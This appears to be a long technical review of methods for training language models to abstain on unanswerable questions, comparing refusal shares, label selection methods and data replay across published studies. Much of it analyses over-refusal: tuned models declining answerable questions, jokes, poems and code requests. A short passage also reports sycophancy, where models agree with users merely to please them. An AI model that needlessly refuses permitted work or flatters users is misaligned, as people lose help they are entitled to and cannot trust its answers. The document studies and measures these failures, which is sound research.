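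Raising the share of unanswerable questions from 0% to 50% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on tests of answerable questions from about 0.55 to 0.45. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from about 0.36 to 0.25, losing nearly a third of its correct answers. The smallest model scored about 0.49 at shares from 1% to 30% and 0.43 at 50%. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It reports accuracy between 0.50 and 0.53 at every share in one passage, but lists the model among those with more noticeable falls in another.

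Raising the share of unanswerable problems from 30% to 50% made Qwen2.5-7B refuse almost no more of them. The earlier calculation also counts against a 50% share. If a model can't tell which problems have answers, it maximises its reward at that share by always abstaining, however good its chances are. At a 10% share, it should abstain only if its chance of solving an answerable problem is below 11%. The study did not separate needless refusals from wrong answers, so it is unclear which caused the loss of accuracy.

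Liang and colleagues did separate them when they trained Abstain-R1 on the same set of rewritten problems with a share of about 30%. They compared it with a version trained without unanswerable data:

| Model | Answerable questions correct | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No unanswerable data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
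| About 30% unanswerable | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data lowered Abstain-R1's accuracy by ten points, and refusals explain the whole loss. On the questions it attempted, Abstain-R1 was right 72% of the time, against 68% for the version trained without unanswerable questions. If the two versions were equally good on the questions Abstain-R1 attempted, the other version got about half of the declined ones right. Abstain-R1 was still eight points more accurate than its starting model.

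### Recognising a person who may be absent

A sweep on a very different task produced a much steeper trade-off. In *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model receives four profiles, each with a photograph, a voice recording and text. It must match a face, a voice or a description to one profile and then answer a question about that person. In 359 of the 750 test questions, the person is not among the four, so the model should abstain.

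Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that accepts text, images and sound. They varied the share of unanswerable examples in the training data from 0% to 50%.

| Model | Answerable questions correct | Absent-person questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| Trained with a 0% share | 43.0% | 0.6% |
| Trained with a 50% share | 24.3% | 63.0% |

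When the training data had no unanswerable examples, the model became better at identifying people and almost stopped abstaining. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples, it abstained far more than the starting model but was 9.7 points less accurate. Oh and colleagues recommend 0.6 to 0.8 unanswerable examples for each answerable one, a range in which accuracy stayed close to the starting model's. They used 0.6 in their main experiments, making 37.5% of the examples unanswerable.

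Even that share did not improve abstention in the main experiments. The model answered 40.9% of answerable questions correctly and declined 26.7% of the absent-person questions, down from 39.6% before training. In mathematics, a 10% share was enough to raise Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rates above 70%. The rewards account for part of the gap. With the share fixed at 37.5%, changing only the rewards for each outcome moved correct abstention between 8.4% and 28.8%.

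### Sweeps in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning has fewer published sweeps. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) has the most fine-grained one. It describes an assistant for bank customers that answers from retrieved passages, built by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA. Each refusal example pairs a real customer question with passages that are on the right topic but lack the answer, and the target response is "I don't know".

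Katerenchuk and colleagues varied the proportion of unanswerable questions from 10% to 30% in steps of two points. They found the best balance at 22% and a sharp loss of recall (the attempt rate) beyond 26%. The paper gives no scores for the individual steps, so the size of the loss is unknown. Their test set has 258 questions, which is probably too few to distinguish 22% from 20% or 24%.

The 22% figure is the ratio of the 17,795 refusal examples to the other 80,853 examples. Refusals make up 18% of the full data set of 98,648. Training ran in two stages, and all the refusals came in the second, where they made up 46% of the data. Someone copying the recipe with "22% unanswerable" could end up with a quite different mix.

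The order of the data mattered more than any step in the sweep. When Katerenchuk and colleagues trained on all the data at once, the model refused 46.5% of the test questions. When they trained on the same data in two stages, it refused 13.2%. Unanswerable questions made up 18% of the training data in both cases. However, the staged version also changed the learning rate between stages.

The staged model may abstain too little. Of the refusals by the model trained on everything at once, 39% were correct, so at least 18% of the test questions had no supported answer. The staged model refused 13.2% of the questions, and 56% of those refusals were correct, so it correctly refused only about 7% of all the questions. That is at most about two-fifths of the questions it should have refused. By this estimate, GPT-4.1's refusal rate of 20.2%, which the paper describes as excessive, was close to the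 proportion of unanswerable questions in the test.

A model can learn how often to refuse even when its training labels carry no information about which questions to refuse. *Sufficient Context* (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer questions from retrieved text. One version of the training data replaced a random 20% of the answers with "I don't know". Another replaced the same share, but only on questions whose retrieved text was insufficient for an answer. Both versions made the model abstain more than training with no refusals did. The random labels could teach the model little except to refuse about one question in five.

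*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests a higher share of such labels. Random refusals in 30% of the supervised examples, followed by reinforcement learning, significantly reduced the accuracy of two models of about 2 billion weights on medical questions and mathematics. The paper suggests that 10% to 20% might work better, but leaves testing this to future work.

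The same study tried an R-Tuning variant, which turns the examples the starting model gets wrong into refusals. Refusals dominated the data, and the paper attributes a "huge loss in accuracy" to them. The share of refusals rises with the number of questions the starting model gets wrong, so anyone using this method on a weak model or a hard subject faces the same problem. The paper proposes capping refusals at 20% to 30% of the data, but this is also untested.

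A model can learn to abstain far more often from one training set than from another with the same share of refusals. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), each training set had 1,000 refusals and 1,000 questions with their original correct answers. A LLaMA model refused 82% of new questions that led to errors unconnected to anything it knew about the subject, after training on refusals that replaced errors of that kind. When the refusals instead replaced errors built on real associations with the subject, the model refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

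Raising the share of unanswerable questions is also an inefficient way to stop confident mistakes. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) define a delusion as an error in which the model is more confident than it is, on average, in its correct answers. When they measured confidence by the probability of the generated text, about a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's errors on TriviaQA were delusions. When they varied the proportion of refusals in supervised fine-tuning, the tuned models still refused delusions less often than ordinary errors. If the share only changes the confidence threshold below which a model refuses, a threshold high enough to catch a delusion would also reject every correct answer of below-average confidence.

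### Why no single share carries over

The best share in these studies ranges from about 10% for some mathematics models to between 37.5% and 44% in *Omni-Persona*. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, can work best with an even higher share of prompts to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and varied the number of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B performed best with two or three harmful prompts for each harmless one, or 67% to 75% of the data, and worse at 1:1 and 5:1. This was a contrastive method, which trains a model to separate its internal responses to the two kinds of prompt, so its best ratio is weak evidence for the best ratio with ordinary abstention labels.

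The training method affects the results even when the questions are largely the same. Liang and colleagues also tried supervised training on written-out solutions to their reinforcement learning problems, for the same number of iterations. This model declined 78.4% of unanswerable questions and got 47.1% of answerable ones right, compared with 68.1% and 57.2% for Abstain-R1, the reinforcement learning model.

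The contrast was reversed on questions about dates and the order of events. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), supervised fine-tuning made models answer too readily, even when the training included abstentions. Reinforcement learning improved abstention on the easy version of the test, but on the hard version the model avoided abstaining and answered many more of the questions it should have declined. A share of unanswerable questions chosen using the easy version would have been a poor choice for the hard one.

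The right share also depends on the questions users will ask. A model that learned its expectations from an even mix will abstain too often if only one user question in twenty is unanswerable. The *Omni-Persona* results show how far this can change a choice between models. The table below applies their published rates to two mixes, counting a correct answer and a correct abstention equally:

| Questions about an absent person | Trained with a 0% share | Starting model | Trained with a 50% share |
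|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of questions | 38.8% right | 34.6% right | 28.2% right |
| 48% of questions (the benchmark's mix) | 22.7% right | 36.7% right | 42.8% right |

The model trained on an even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions overtakes the starting model only when more than about 29% of the questions concern an absent person, assuming a wrong answer is no worse than a needless refusal. If confusing one person with another does more harm than saying "I don't know", the threshold is lower.

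## Choosing which questions get a refusal label

As the previous section noted, two training sets with the same share of unanswerable questions can have very different effects. The choice of questions that keep their answers also matters. In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with "I don't know" as the target for four in every five. They then repeated the training with the same refusals and changed only the thousand or so questions that kept their answers. When these were the known questions that the starting model knew least well, the tuned model declined 11% of new MMLU questions and got 64% right. When they were the questions it knew best, the tuned model declined 43% and got 50% right. The starting model got 67% right.

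What a model learns from a refusal label therefore depends on how the refused questions differ from the answered ones, and the trainer chooses both sets of questions.

### Labels that contradict each other

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much of the same team, argues that labelling questions only by whether the model answers them correctly, as R-Tuning does, produces contradictory labels, which cause over-refusal.

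A static conflict occurs when two nearly identical questions get opposite labels. For example, a model that gets one question about contract law right and a very similar one wrong would be trained to answer the first and refuse the second. To count these conflicts, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of the questions, which are long lists of numbers. They matched each question labelled for refusal with the most similar question labelled for answering, and recorded a conflict if the similarity exceeded 0.97, where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction. Labelling by correctness alone left many conflicts across several models and question sets.

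A dynamic conflict is a label that becomes outdated because the model's knowledge changes during training. In a step they called "rehearsal", the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 1,000 questions that it already answered correctly with near certainty. Before this, the model gave the right option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 MMLU questions. Afterward, that probability was higher on 3,571 of them, or 69%. On TriviaQA, where they scored ten sampled answers per question, the figure was only 12%. Any rise counted, however small, so the 69% overstates how many labels had become wrong.

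### How CRaFT selects examples

Their remedy, CRaFT, tries to remove both kinds of conflict before the real training starts:

1. Measure the starting model's correctness and certainty on every question. For multiple choice, correctness is the probability of the right letter, and certainty is higher when the probability concentrates on one letter. For open questions, correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, and certainty is how similar the ten are to each other.
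2. Run the rehearsal on a copy of the model and measure again.
3. Discard each unknown question on which correctness rose, since its refusal label may go stale.
4. Among the known questions, keep the ones with the highest certainty and leave their answers alone. Among the remaining unknown questions, keep the ones with the lowest certainty and replace their answers with "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the original model on the result, with four refusals for each answer.

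The fourth step creates a gap between the two groups. It also leaves out questions that the model confidently gets wrong, which the previous section called delusions. Users are least able to spot these errors.

Zhu and colleagues justify using certainty with a mathematical argument that a tiny change in the internal representation can flip the model's answer from right to wrong, while certainty changes gradually. This holds for the answer the model picks, but on multiple-choice questions CRaFT measures the probability of the right letter, which changes as smoothly as certainty does. Most of the benefit probably comes from discarding borderline questions, because any cut-off would otherwise put questions with similar representations on opposite sides.

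The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on new MMLU questions were as follows, with the declined share worked out from the other two:

| Basis for choosing labels | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| Correctness | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Correctness and rehearsal | 62.1% | 18.4% | 19.5% |
| Correctness and certainty | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27.2% |
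| All three (CRaFT) | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |

CRaFT was designed to reduce over-refusal, but here it refused more than twice as many questions as the plain recipe, which bases refusal labels on correctness alone. Its share of correct answers across all questions was also 10.6 percentage points lower. Assuming fine-tuning didn't change which questions the model could answer correctly, about 36% of CRaFT's refusals were on questions the starting model had answered correctly, compared with 20% for the plain recipe. CRaFT was more reliable when it did answer, getting 85% of attempted questions right compared with 75% for the plain recipe.

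These results fit the conflict theory badly. The labels with the most conflicts produced the fewest refusals, both here and in the experiment that opened this section. Contradictory labels seem to weaken the training, so the model refuses too little, and cleaner labels teach it to refuse more. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own comparison in the GRAIT paper.

The share of refusals may also have varied between versions, although the setup specifies the same mix of answers and refusals for each. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rehearsal filter would leave only about 1,600 unknown MMLU questions to fill 4,000 refusal places, so either the cut-off or the mix may have differed.

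The researchers ranked the methods by a "truthful helpfulness score", which simplifies to

$$\text{THS} = P_c - P_w \times \frac{P_c^{0}}{P_w^{0}}$$

where *P*c and *P*w are the tuned model's correct and wrong shares, and the ratio on the right comes from the starting model. Refusing at random scores about zero. For Llama-3 on MMLU the ratio is about 2, so one wrong answer cancels two right ones, and CRaFT wins easily, by 34.0 to 20.4. If a wrong answer cancelled only one right answer, the scores would be 43.7 and 42.3. Whether CRaFT's labels are much better or only slightly better therefore depends on how costly a wrong answer is.

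### GRAIT: choosing examples by their gradients

GRAIT replaces certainty with a measure taken from the training process itself. The gradient of an example is the list of directions and amounts by which its loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Suppose the trainer takes one step on a training example. The loss on some other example then falls by roughly

$$\mathcal{I} = \eta\,\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},\ \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} \rangle$$

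where η is the learning rate and the angle brackets multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. When the gradients point the same way, practice on one example helps with the other.

For every unknown question, GRAIT computes the gradient of the reply "I don't know". It keeps the questions whose gradients best match the average, since they most efficiently teach the model to refuse in general. It then computes the average gradient for refusing the known questions, which is the direction of over-refusal, and subtracts it from the first average. Refusal examples that match this difference more closely get more weight in the loss, because they teach the model to refuse unknown questions more than known ones. From the known questions, GRAIT takes those with the highest correctness.

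The GRAIT paper compares the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using LoRA for all training. Each cell gives the correct share, then the wrong share. The models in the last two columns were trained on TriviaQA, so Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was not part of their training.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.8 / 33.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
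| Starting model, told it may decline | 50.0 / 17.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 | 56.6 / 28.3 | 25.1 / 74.9 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 57.8 / 27.7 | 27.0 / 57.6 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 / 6.9 | 55.3 / 18.3 | 21.9 / 38.8 |

Careful selection worked well on TriviaQA, where GRAIT's error rate was ten points lower than R-Tuning's and its rate of correct answers only 1.3 points lower. The trade-off was better still for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat on MMLU, where errors fell by 12.5 points and accuracy by one. But on the new questions in Natural Questions, a one-line instruction telling the untuned model that it may decline cut errors as much as GRAIT did and left the rate of correct answers nine points higher.

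GRAIT's weighting, which is aimed at over-refusal, does little. Across two models and four test sets, adding it raised the share of correct answers by between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points. The share rose in all eight comparisons, so the gain is probably real, but it is small next to the losses in the table. The gradient-based selection also seems to achieve little by itself. When the researchers drew the known questions at random and changed nothing else, GRAIT got 61.4% of MMLU questions right and 20.5% wrong, almost the same as R-Tuning. Most of GRAIT's reduction in errors appeared only when the answered examples were ones the model knew very well.

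Zhu and colleagues compared how strongly each refusal example pushed the model to decline unknown questions with how strongly it pushed the model to decline known ones. The correlation was 0.886, so the examples that best teach refusal also tend to best teach over-refusal. This limits how much weighting can help, and they conclude that choosing and weighting examples can ease the problem but not eliminate it.

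### Answers the model does not know

As the first section explained, answered examples can also do harm if they contain facts the model has never learned. In an experiment from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts first reached 93% on held-out known facts. That score fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn the unknown facts. It stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

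Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that more accurate training data can make a model less accurate. When Llama-2 7B wrote biographies with the help of retrieved documents, a fact-checker could support 55% of the claims, up from 39% without the documents. But a model fine-tuned on the retrieval-aided biographies scored 35.7%, while one fine-tuned on the unaided ones scored 37.9%.

The FLAME method sorts training prompts by whether they call for facts. Factual prompts get answers sampled from the pre-trained model, and the rest keep their human-written answers. On Llama-2 70B, this raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. A judge model preferred FLAME's replies to those of the ordinarily tuned model on 51.2% of 805 general requests, so there was no sign that instruction following got worse. Without the sorting step, that figure fell to 47.6%.

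### Recall Rewrite

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle claim by claim. It studies the first round of instruction tuning, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, so it compares its models with an ordinarily tuned one rather than with a finished assistant before abstention training. The data are 3,468 opening questions from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations.

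Their method, Recall Rewrite, tests whether the pre-trained model can recall each claim in a training answer. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini splits the answer into single claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. GPT-5-mini then writes five questions for each remaining claim. The pre-trained model answers each question twice, and GPT-5-mini labels each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or writes a refusal instead if too little remains.

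One training answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten test answers from Qwen 3 4B gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the rewritten answer left the figure out. Another answer correctly named a Beatles song from a line of its lyrics, but the model attributed the line to U2 every time, so the whole answer became a refusal. Across the data set, the procedure removed 21% of the claims that depended on knowledge, turned 302 answers (8.7%) into refusals, and cost about $44.

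To find out whether the known claims really matter, Becker and colleagues trained three more models on the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals each. They varied only the proportion of known claims among the factual claims in the answers. They then asked each model for 500 short biographies:

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined | Supported claims, when it answered | Total supported claims |
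|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

After training on the same 302 refusals, one fine-tuned model declined to write 43% of biographies and another declined under 1%. Refusal examples seem to have little effect when the other training answers state things the model doesn't know. Those answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims at 100% and 12.6 at 0%, but length is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The test covered only one base model.

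### Fewer false claims and more refusals

In the main comparison, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36% to 56%. On WildHalu, a set of questions about people, products and places that users mention in chats, it raised the share from 77% to 84%. FLAME did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because a 4-billion-parameter model gets so many facts wrong that its own answers make poor training targets. Two other methods fell in between. UNIT-cut deletes claims to which the model assigns a low probability, and Evidence Rewrite checks the model's own answers against Wikipedia.

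FActScore, another of the paper's measures, makes Recall Rewrite look better than it is. The score averages the share of supported claims across replies and counts each refusal as fully supported. On biographies, it rose from 34 to 76, but 252 of the 500 replies were refusals, and the average over the other 248 is about 52. The total number of supported claims fell by half on biographies and by a quarter on WildHalu.

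Most of those refusals were justified. The ordinarily tuned model attempted 248 of the 252 biographies that Recall Rewrite declined, and in 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. On WildHalu, however, 8 of the 55 refusals were about subjects the ordinary model got mostly right, including the blood thinner Lovenox, where all 21 of its claims were correct.

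Over-refusal was much worse on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The published precision and recall give the rates below, with ordinary fine-tuning first and Recall Rewrite second:

| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
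| Real question with a made-up noun | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Needless refusals roughly doubled in every set. The share of unanswerable questions declined plus the share of answerable ones attempted, the sum used in the section on measurement, rose by 7.5 points for invented concepts and 5.3 for made-up nouns, but fell by 3.5 for false premises. Recall Rewrite thus became only slightly better at telling the two kinds of question apart, and most of the extra refusals came from greater caution. Training on fewer refusals can reduce that caution. With 100 refusal examples instead of 302, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, but the share of its claims that were supported dropped to 44%.

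### What happens outside question answering

The CRaFT and GRAIT papers test only multiple-choice and trivia questions, so they can't show whether a tuned model still does mathematics or writes code. Son and colleagues supply part of the answer for CRaFT. They used it to train three models for their study of refusals and tested GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set:

| Model | Before | After CRaFT | After CRaFT, then safety training |
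|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5% | 42.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.6% | 37.5% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 47.6% | 45.2% | 51.8% |

Two of the three models lost more than 20 points on the mathematics test, far beyond the noise on a test of this size. Their MMLU scores did not reveal the loss, since both gained two or three points. They also refused more harmless requests that look harmful, up from 26% to 60% for Llama and from 35% to 55% for Qwen. Son and colleagues don't say how many of the lost mathematics answers were refusals. The later training, which taught the models not to refuse such requests, restored their mathematics scores, so the ability had probably not disappeared.

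Becker and colleagues tested more broadly. They ran coding, mathematics and instruction-following tests, as well as TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, on every version of Qwen 3 4B:

| Training method | Average | HumanEval+ (code) | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.8 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 57.5 | 54.4 |
| FLAME | 69.4 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
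| UNIT-cut | 68.5 | 83.0 | 81.6 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 68.2 | 85.6 | 82.6 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| Recall Rewrite | 68.9 | 84.3 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 55.5 |

Recall Rewrite's average is only 0.9 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. But the coding score is a weak measure of refusals because it counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works, so a model could refuse most of the time without lowering its score.

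Becker and colleagues read the individual replies behind the two largest drops, in mathematics and instruction following. On GSM8K, the ordinary model solved 102 problems that the Recall Rewrite model missed, and missed 71 that it solved. Neither model refused anything, and the errors were simple slips, such as working out a $3 tip on a $15 pizza and forgetting to add it to the bill. Becker and colleagues attribute the 2.3-point gap to variation between training runs, which is plausible. The paired standard error is about one point, so the two models do seem to differ, but with one run of each recipe, nobody can tell whether the labels are responsible.

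The instruction-following gap comes from refusals. Recall Rewrite refused 30 of the 541 IFEval prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. It passed 13% of those 30, while the ordinary model passed 67%. On the 504 prompts where Recall Rewrite's reply contained no refusal phrase, the two models scored 56.3% and 56.5%.

The model probably learned this from mistakes in its training labels. The 302 refusals in the training data included replies to "Tell me a funny joke!" and to a request for a cat drawn in text characters. Code appeared in 31% of the refused examples and 14% of the rest. In one case, the procedure removed a single claim about how to number a sequence, and GPT-5-mini then refused to supply a Python program that the claim did not affect. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding a refusal when the procedure has removed nothing, but that rule would correct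 only 7 of the 302 refusals. In 114 of the 302, the answer had lost at most a quarter of its factual claims.

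## Mixing in ordinary instruction data and replaying old data

Models trained with Recall Rewrite refused to write jokes and poems because mislabelled examples taught them to. Better labels would fix that fault, but a data set of factual questions, however well labelled, still contains nothing about writing a poem or a program. The usual remedy is to train on ordinary requests at the same time, with ordinary answers as targets. The trainer then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

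$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{abstain}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The first loss covers the abstention data, both the refusals and the answered questions. The second covers the ordinary data, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets its weight. Researchers call this mixing replay, or rehearsal, when the ordinary data is the kind the model learned from earlier.

### How ordinary examples pull the weights back

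Each training step follows the weighted sum of the two gradients. If *g*A is the gradient of the abstention loss and *g*O that of the ordinary loss, a step with learning rate η changes the ordinary loss by roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} \approx -\eta\left[(1-\lambda)\langle g_A, g_O\rangle + \lambda\lVert g_O\rVert^2\right]$$

When the abstention examples push the weights in a direction that harms other tasks, the inner product of the two gradients is negative and the ordinary loss tends to rise. The ordinary examples push that loss back down, because the squared length of *g*O can't be negative. The two effects cancel when λ/(1 − λ) equals −⟨*g*A, *g*O⟩ divided by that squared length. If the gradients are equally long and conflict mildly, so that this ratio is 0.2, the effects cancel at λ = 1/6. If the abstention gradient is five times as long, as it may be early in training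 when the model still gives refusals low probability, they cancel at λ = 1/2. The value of λ that protects other abilities therefore depends on the data and changes during training.

The ordinary examples also protect only the abilities they exercise. The gradient from a batch of poems does little to preserve the weights used to solve equations.

Published mixing proportions don't always give λ directly. If refusals are 10 tokens long and ordinary replies are 300, a data set with equal numbers of each has 97% of its reply tokens in ordinary replies. With a loss averaged over tokens, λ is 0.97, although the trainer would describe the mix as half and half.

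### Two jobs for answered examples

Answered examples serve two purposes. Those that closely resemble unanswerable questions teach the model when to abstain. For example, the prednisone question from AbstentionBench leaves out the dog's weight. A version that gives the weight as 10 kg has an answer, 50 mg, and the model can get both right only by checking whether the weight is there. Other examples, such as a request to sort a list in Python, are included to preserve the model's ability to program and don't teach it to check for missing information.

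Leaving out the neighbouring questions should make the model over-refuse similar questions, which lowers its attempt rate. Leaving out the unrelated data should lower scores on code, mathematics or writing. Earlier results fit this division. In the GRAIT experiment, changing only the set of known questions that kept their answers greatly changed how often the model declined. Two of the models that Son and colleagues tuned with CRaFT lost much of their grade-school mathematics ability while their MMLU scores rose slightly.

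Adding unrelated data also dilutes the refusals. If 20% of the abstention examples call for a refusal and λ is one half by number of examples, refusals make up 10% of the combined data. How much this weakens abstention depends on how well the model separates the two kinds of prompt. A model that easily tells a coding request from a trivia question can learn to refuse one in five trivia questions and almost no coding requests.

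### Replaying the model's own replies

The most direct source of replay data is the original training set, but usually only the model's developer has it. If the model went through reinforcement learning after instruction tuning, replaying the old instruction data also pulls it back towards the version that existed before reinforcement learning.

Anyone with access to the starting model can instead give it ordinary prompts and use its own replies as targets. Write *P*₀ for the starting model and *P*θ for the model in training. The average loss on replies sampled from *P*₀ is

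$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_0}\left[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = H(P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The first term is the starting model's loss on its own replies, which training can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The two models are identical when training begins, so the loss is at its minimum and its average gradient is zero. The replayed replies affect the weights only after the abstention examples have moved them, and their average gradient then opposes the change in the model's output distribution. Replies from a person or another model, even better ones, have a nonzero average gradient from the first step because they differ from what the model would write. *SelfAug* (2025), which studies fine-tuning for answering from retrieved documents, reports a clear link between how far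 a model's output distribution shifts and how much it forgets, especially in following instructions.

The identity holds for averages over many samples, but training for several epochs on one sampled reply per prompt teaches the model that reply's particular wording.

Self-generated targets include the model's mistakes. For mathematics this does limited harm, since the replay holds the model at its old error rate, but for abstention it can undermine the training. If a replay prompt asks for a biography of an obscure archer, the starting model will invent one, and that invention becomes a target in the half of the data meant to be harmless. Factual prompts in replay sets for abstention therefore need the same check as the abstention data. FLAME's results in the previous section show that replacing the model's answers with more accurate ones from outside is not a safe fix.

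### Reconstructing instructions that nobody published

The starting model can also supply the prompts. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on medical questions, a case of ordinary fine-tuning with no abstention involved. Meta has not released that model's instruction data, so they reconstructed something like it in three steps:

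1. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Having seen many user messages after that marker, the model wrote one of its own. They repeated this 100,000 times.
2. The starting model, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three replies to every instruction.
3. The same three models scored all nine replies out of 5, and the reply with the highest average became the target.

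They mixed the result with the medical data so that 17% of the examples were medical and 83% were replay. They then trained other copies with public instruction sets in place of the reconstructed one, keeping the proportions and total size the same. The table gives some of their results. The average also includes GPQA, the graduate science test.

| Replay data | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) | MATH, hardest level | Average |
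|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no fine-tuning | 46.7 | 81.0 | 23.3 | 39.0 |
| Reconstructed, best of nine replies | 46.7 | 81.9 | 23.3 | 39.2 |
| Reconstructed, starting model's own single reply | 46.1 | 81.3 | 23.1 | 38.8 |
| Evol-Instruct | 45.8 | 82.5 | 22.3 | 38.8 |
| WildChat | 45.8 | 81.3 | 22.1 | 38.4 |
| Tulu V2 Mix | 46.5 | 82.7 | 16.6 | 37.5 |
| GenQA | 43.3 | 80.4 | 15.4 | 35.9 |

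Instruction following was easy to preserve, and it rose slightly with seven of the eight public sets. Hard mathematics was not easy to preserve, and scores fell by one to eight points depending on the set. The hardest level of MATH has about 1,300 problems, so the standard error is about 1.2 points. The losses with GenQA and Tulu are therefore real, while the differences among the top four rows of the table are mostly within the noise. Evol-Instruct, a public set, did as well on average as the starting model's own single replies.

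Ding and Wang attribute the losses to a mismatch in content. Their reconstructed instructions included a large share of mathematics, code and reasoning, while many public sets consist mostly of general conversation. That is plausible, but the comparison changed the replies along with the instructions. Training on the starting model's replies to the public instructions would have separated the two effects, but they did not test this. They also did not train on the medical data alone, so the study shows which replay data did the least harm but not how much harm replay prevented. At their very low learning rate of one millionth, the medical data alone might have done little harm.

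Using the best of nine replies gives up some of the theoretical advantage of self-generated targets, because the chosen replies are no longer typical of the starting model. Here this did not measurably lower the average, which was 38.8 with one unfiltered reply, 39.1 when the starting model chose among its own three, and 39.2 with all three models. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

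### Replaying original data to reduce sycophancy

In an older study, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) had access to the original data. They trained Google's Flan-PaLM models not to be sycophantic, that is, not to agree with users merely to please them. This is honesty training in a broad sense, though the models did not learn to abstain. In each synthetic example, a user states an opinion on a simple claim, such as whether "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and the target reply depends only on whether the claim is true. Wei and colleagues removed claims that the model could not judge without the user's opinion, because on those it could only have learned to agree or disagree at random.

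They mixed five parts of this data with one part of the instruction data originally used to train Flan-PaLM, so λ was about 0.17, and trained for 1,000 steps. The models then repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10% less often on questions with no correct answer. Wei and colleagues also tested general capabilities on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each cell below gives the score before and after training.

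| Model | MMLU | MMLU, with reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Hard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 49.5 → 48.7 | 39.7 → 42.8 | 36.2 → 36.5 | 30.5 → 31.6 |
| 62B | 59.8 → 58.8 | 56.2 → 56.0 | 47.1 → 46.1 | 44.9 → 46.1 |
| 62B, longer pre-training | 65.3 → 63.7 | 62.9 → 61.4 | 50.5 → 50.4 | 54.4 → 54.5 |
| 540B | 73.1 → 72.8 | 69.8 → 70.2 | 57.8 → 58.4 | 66.2 → 67.1 |

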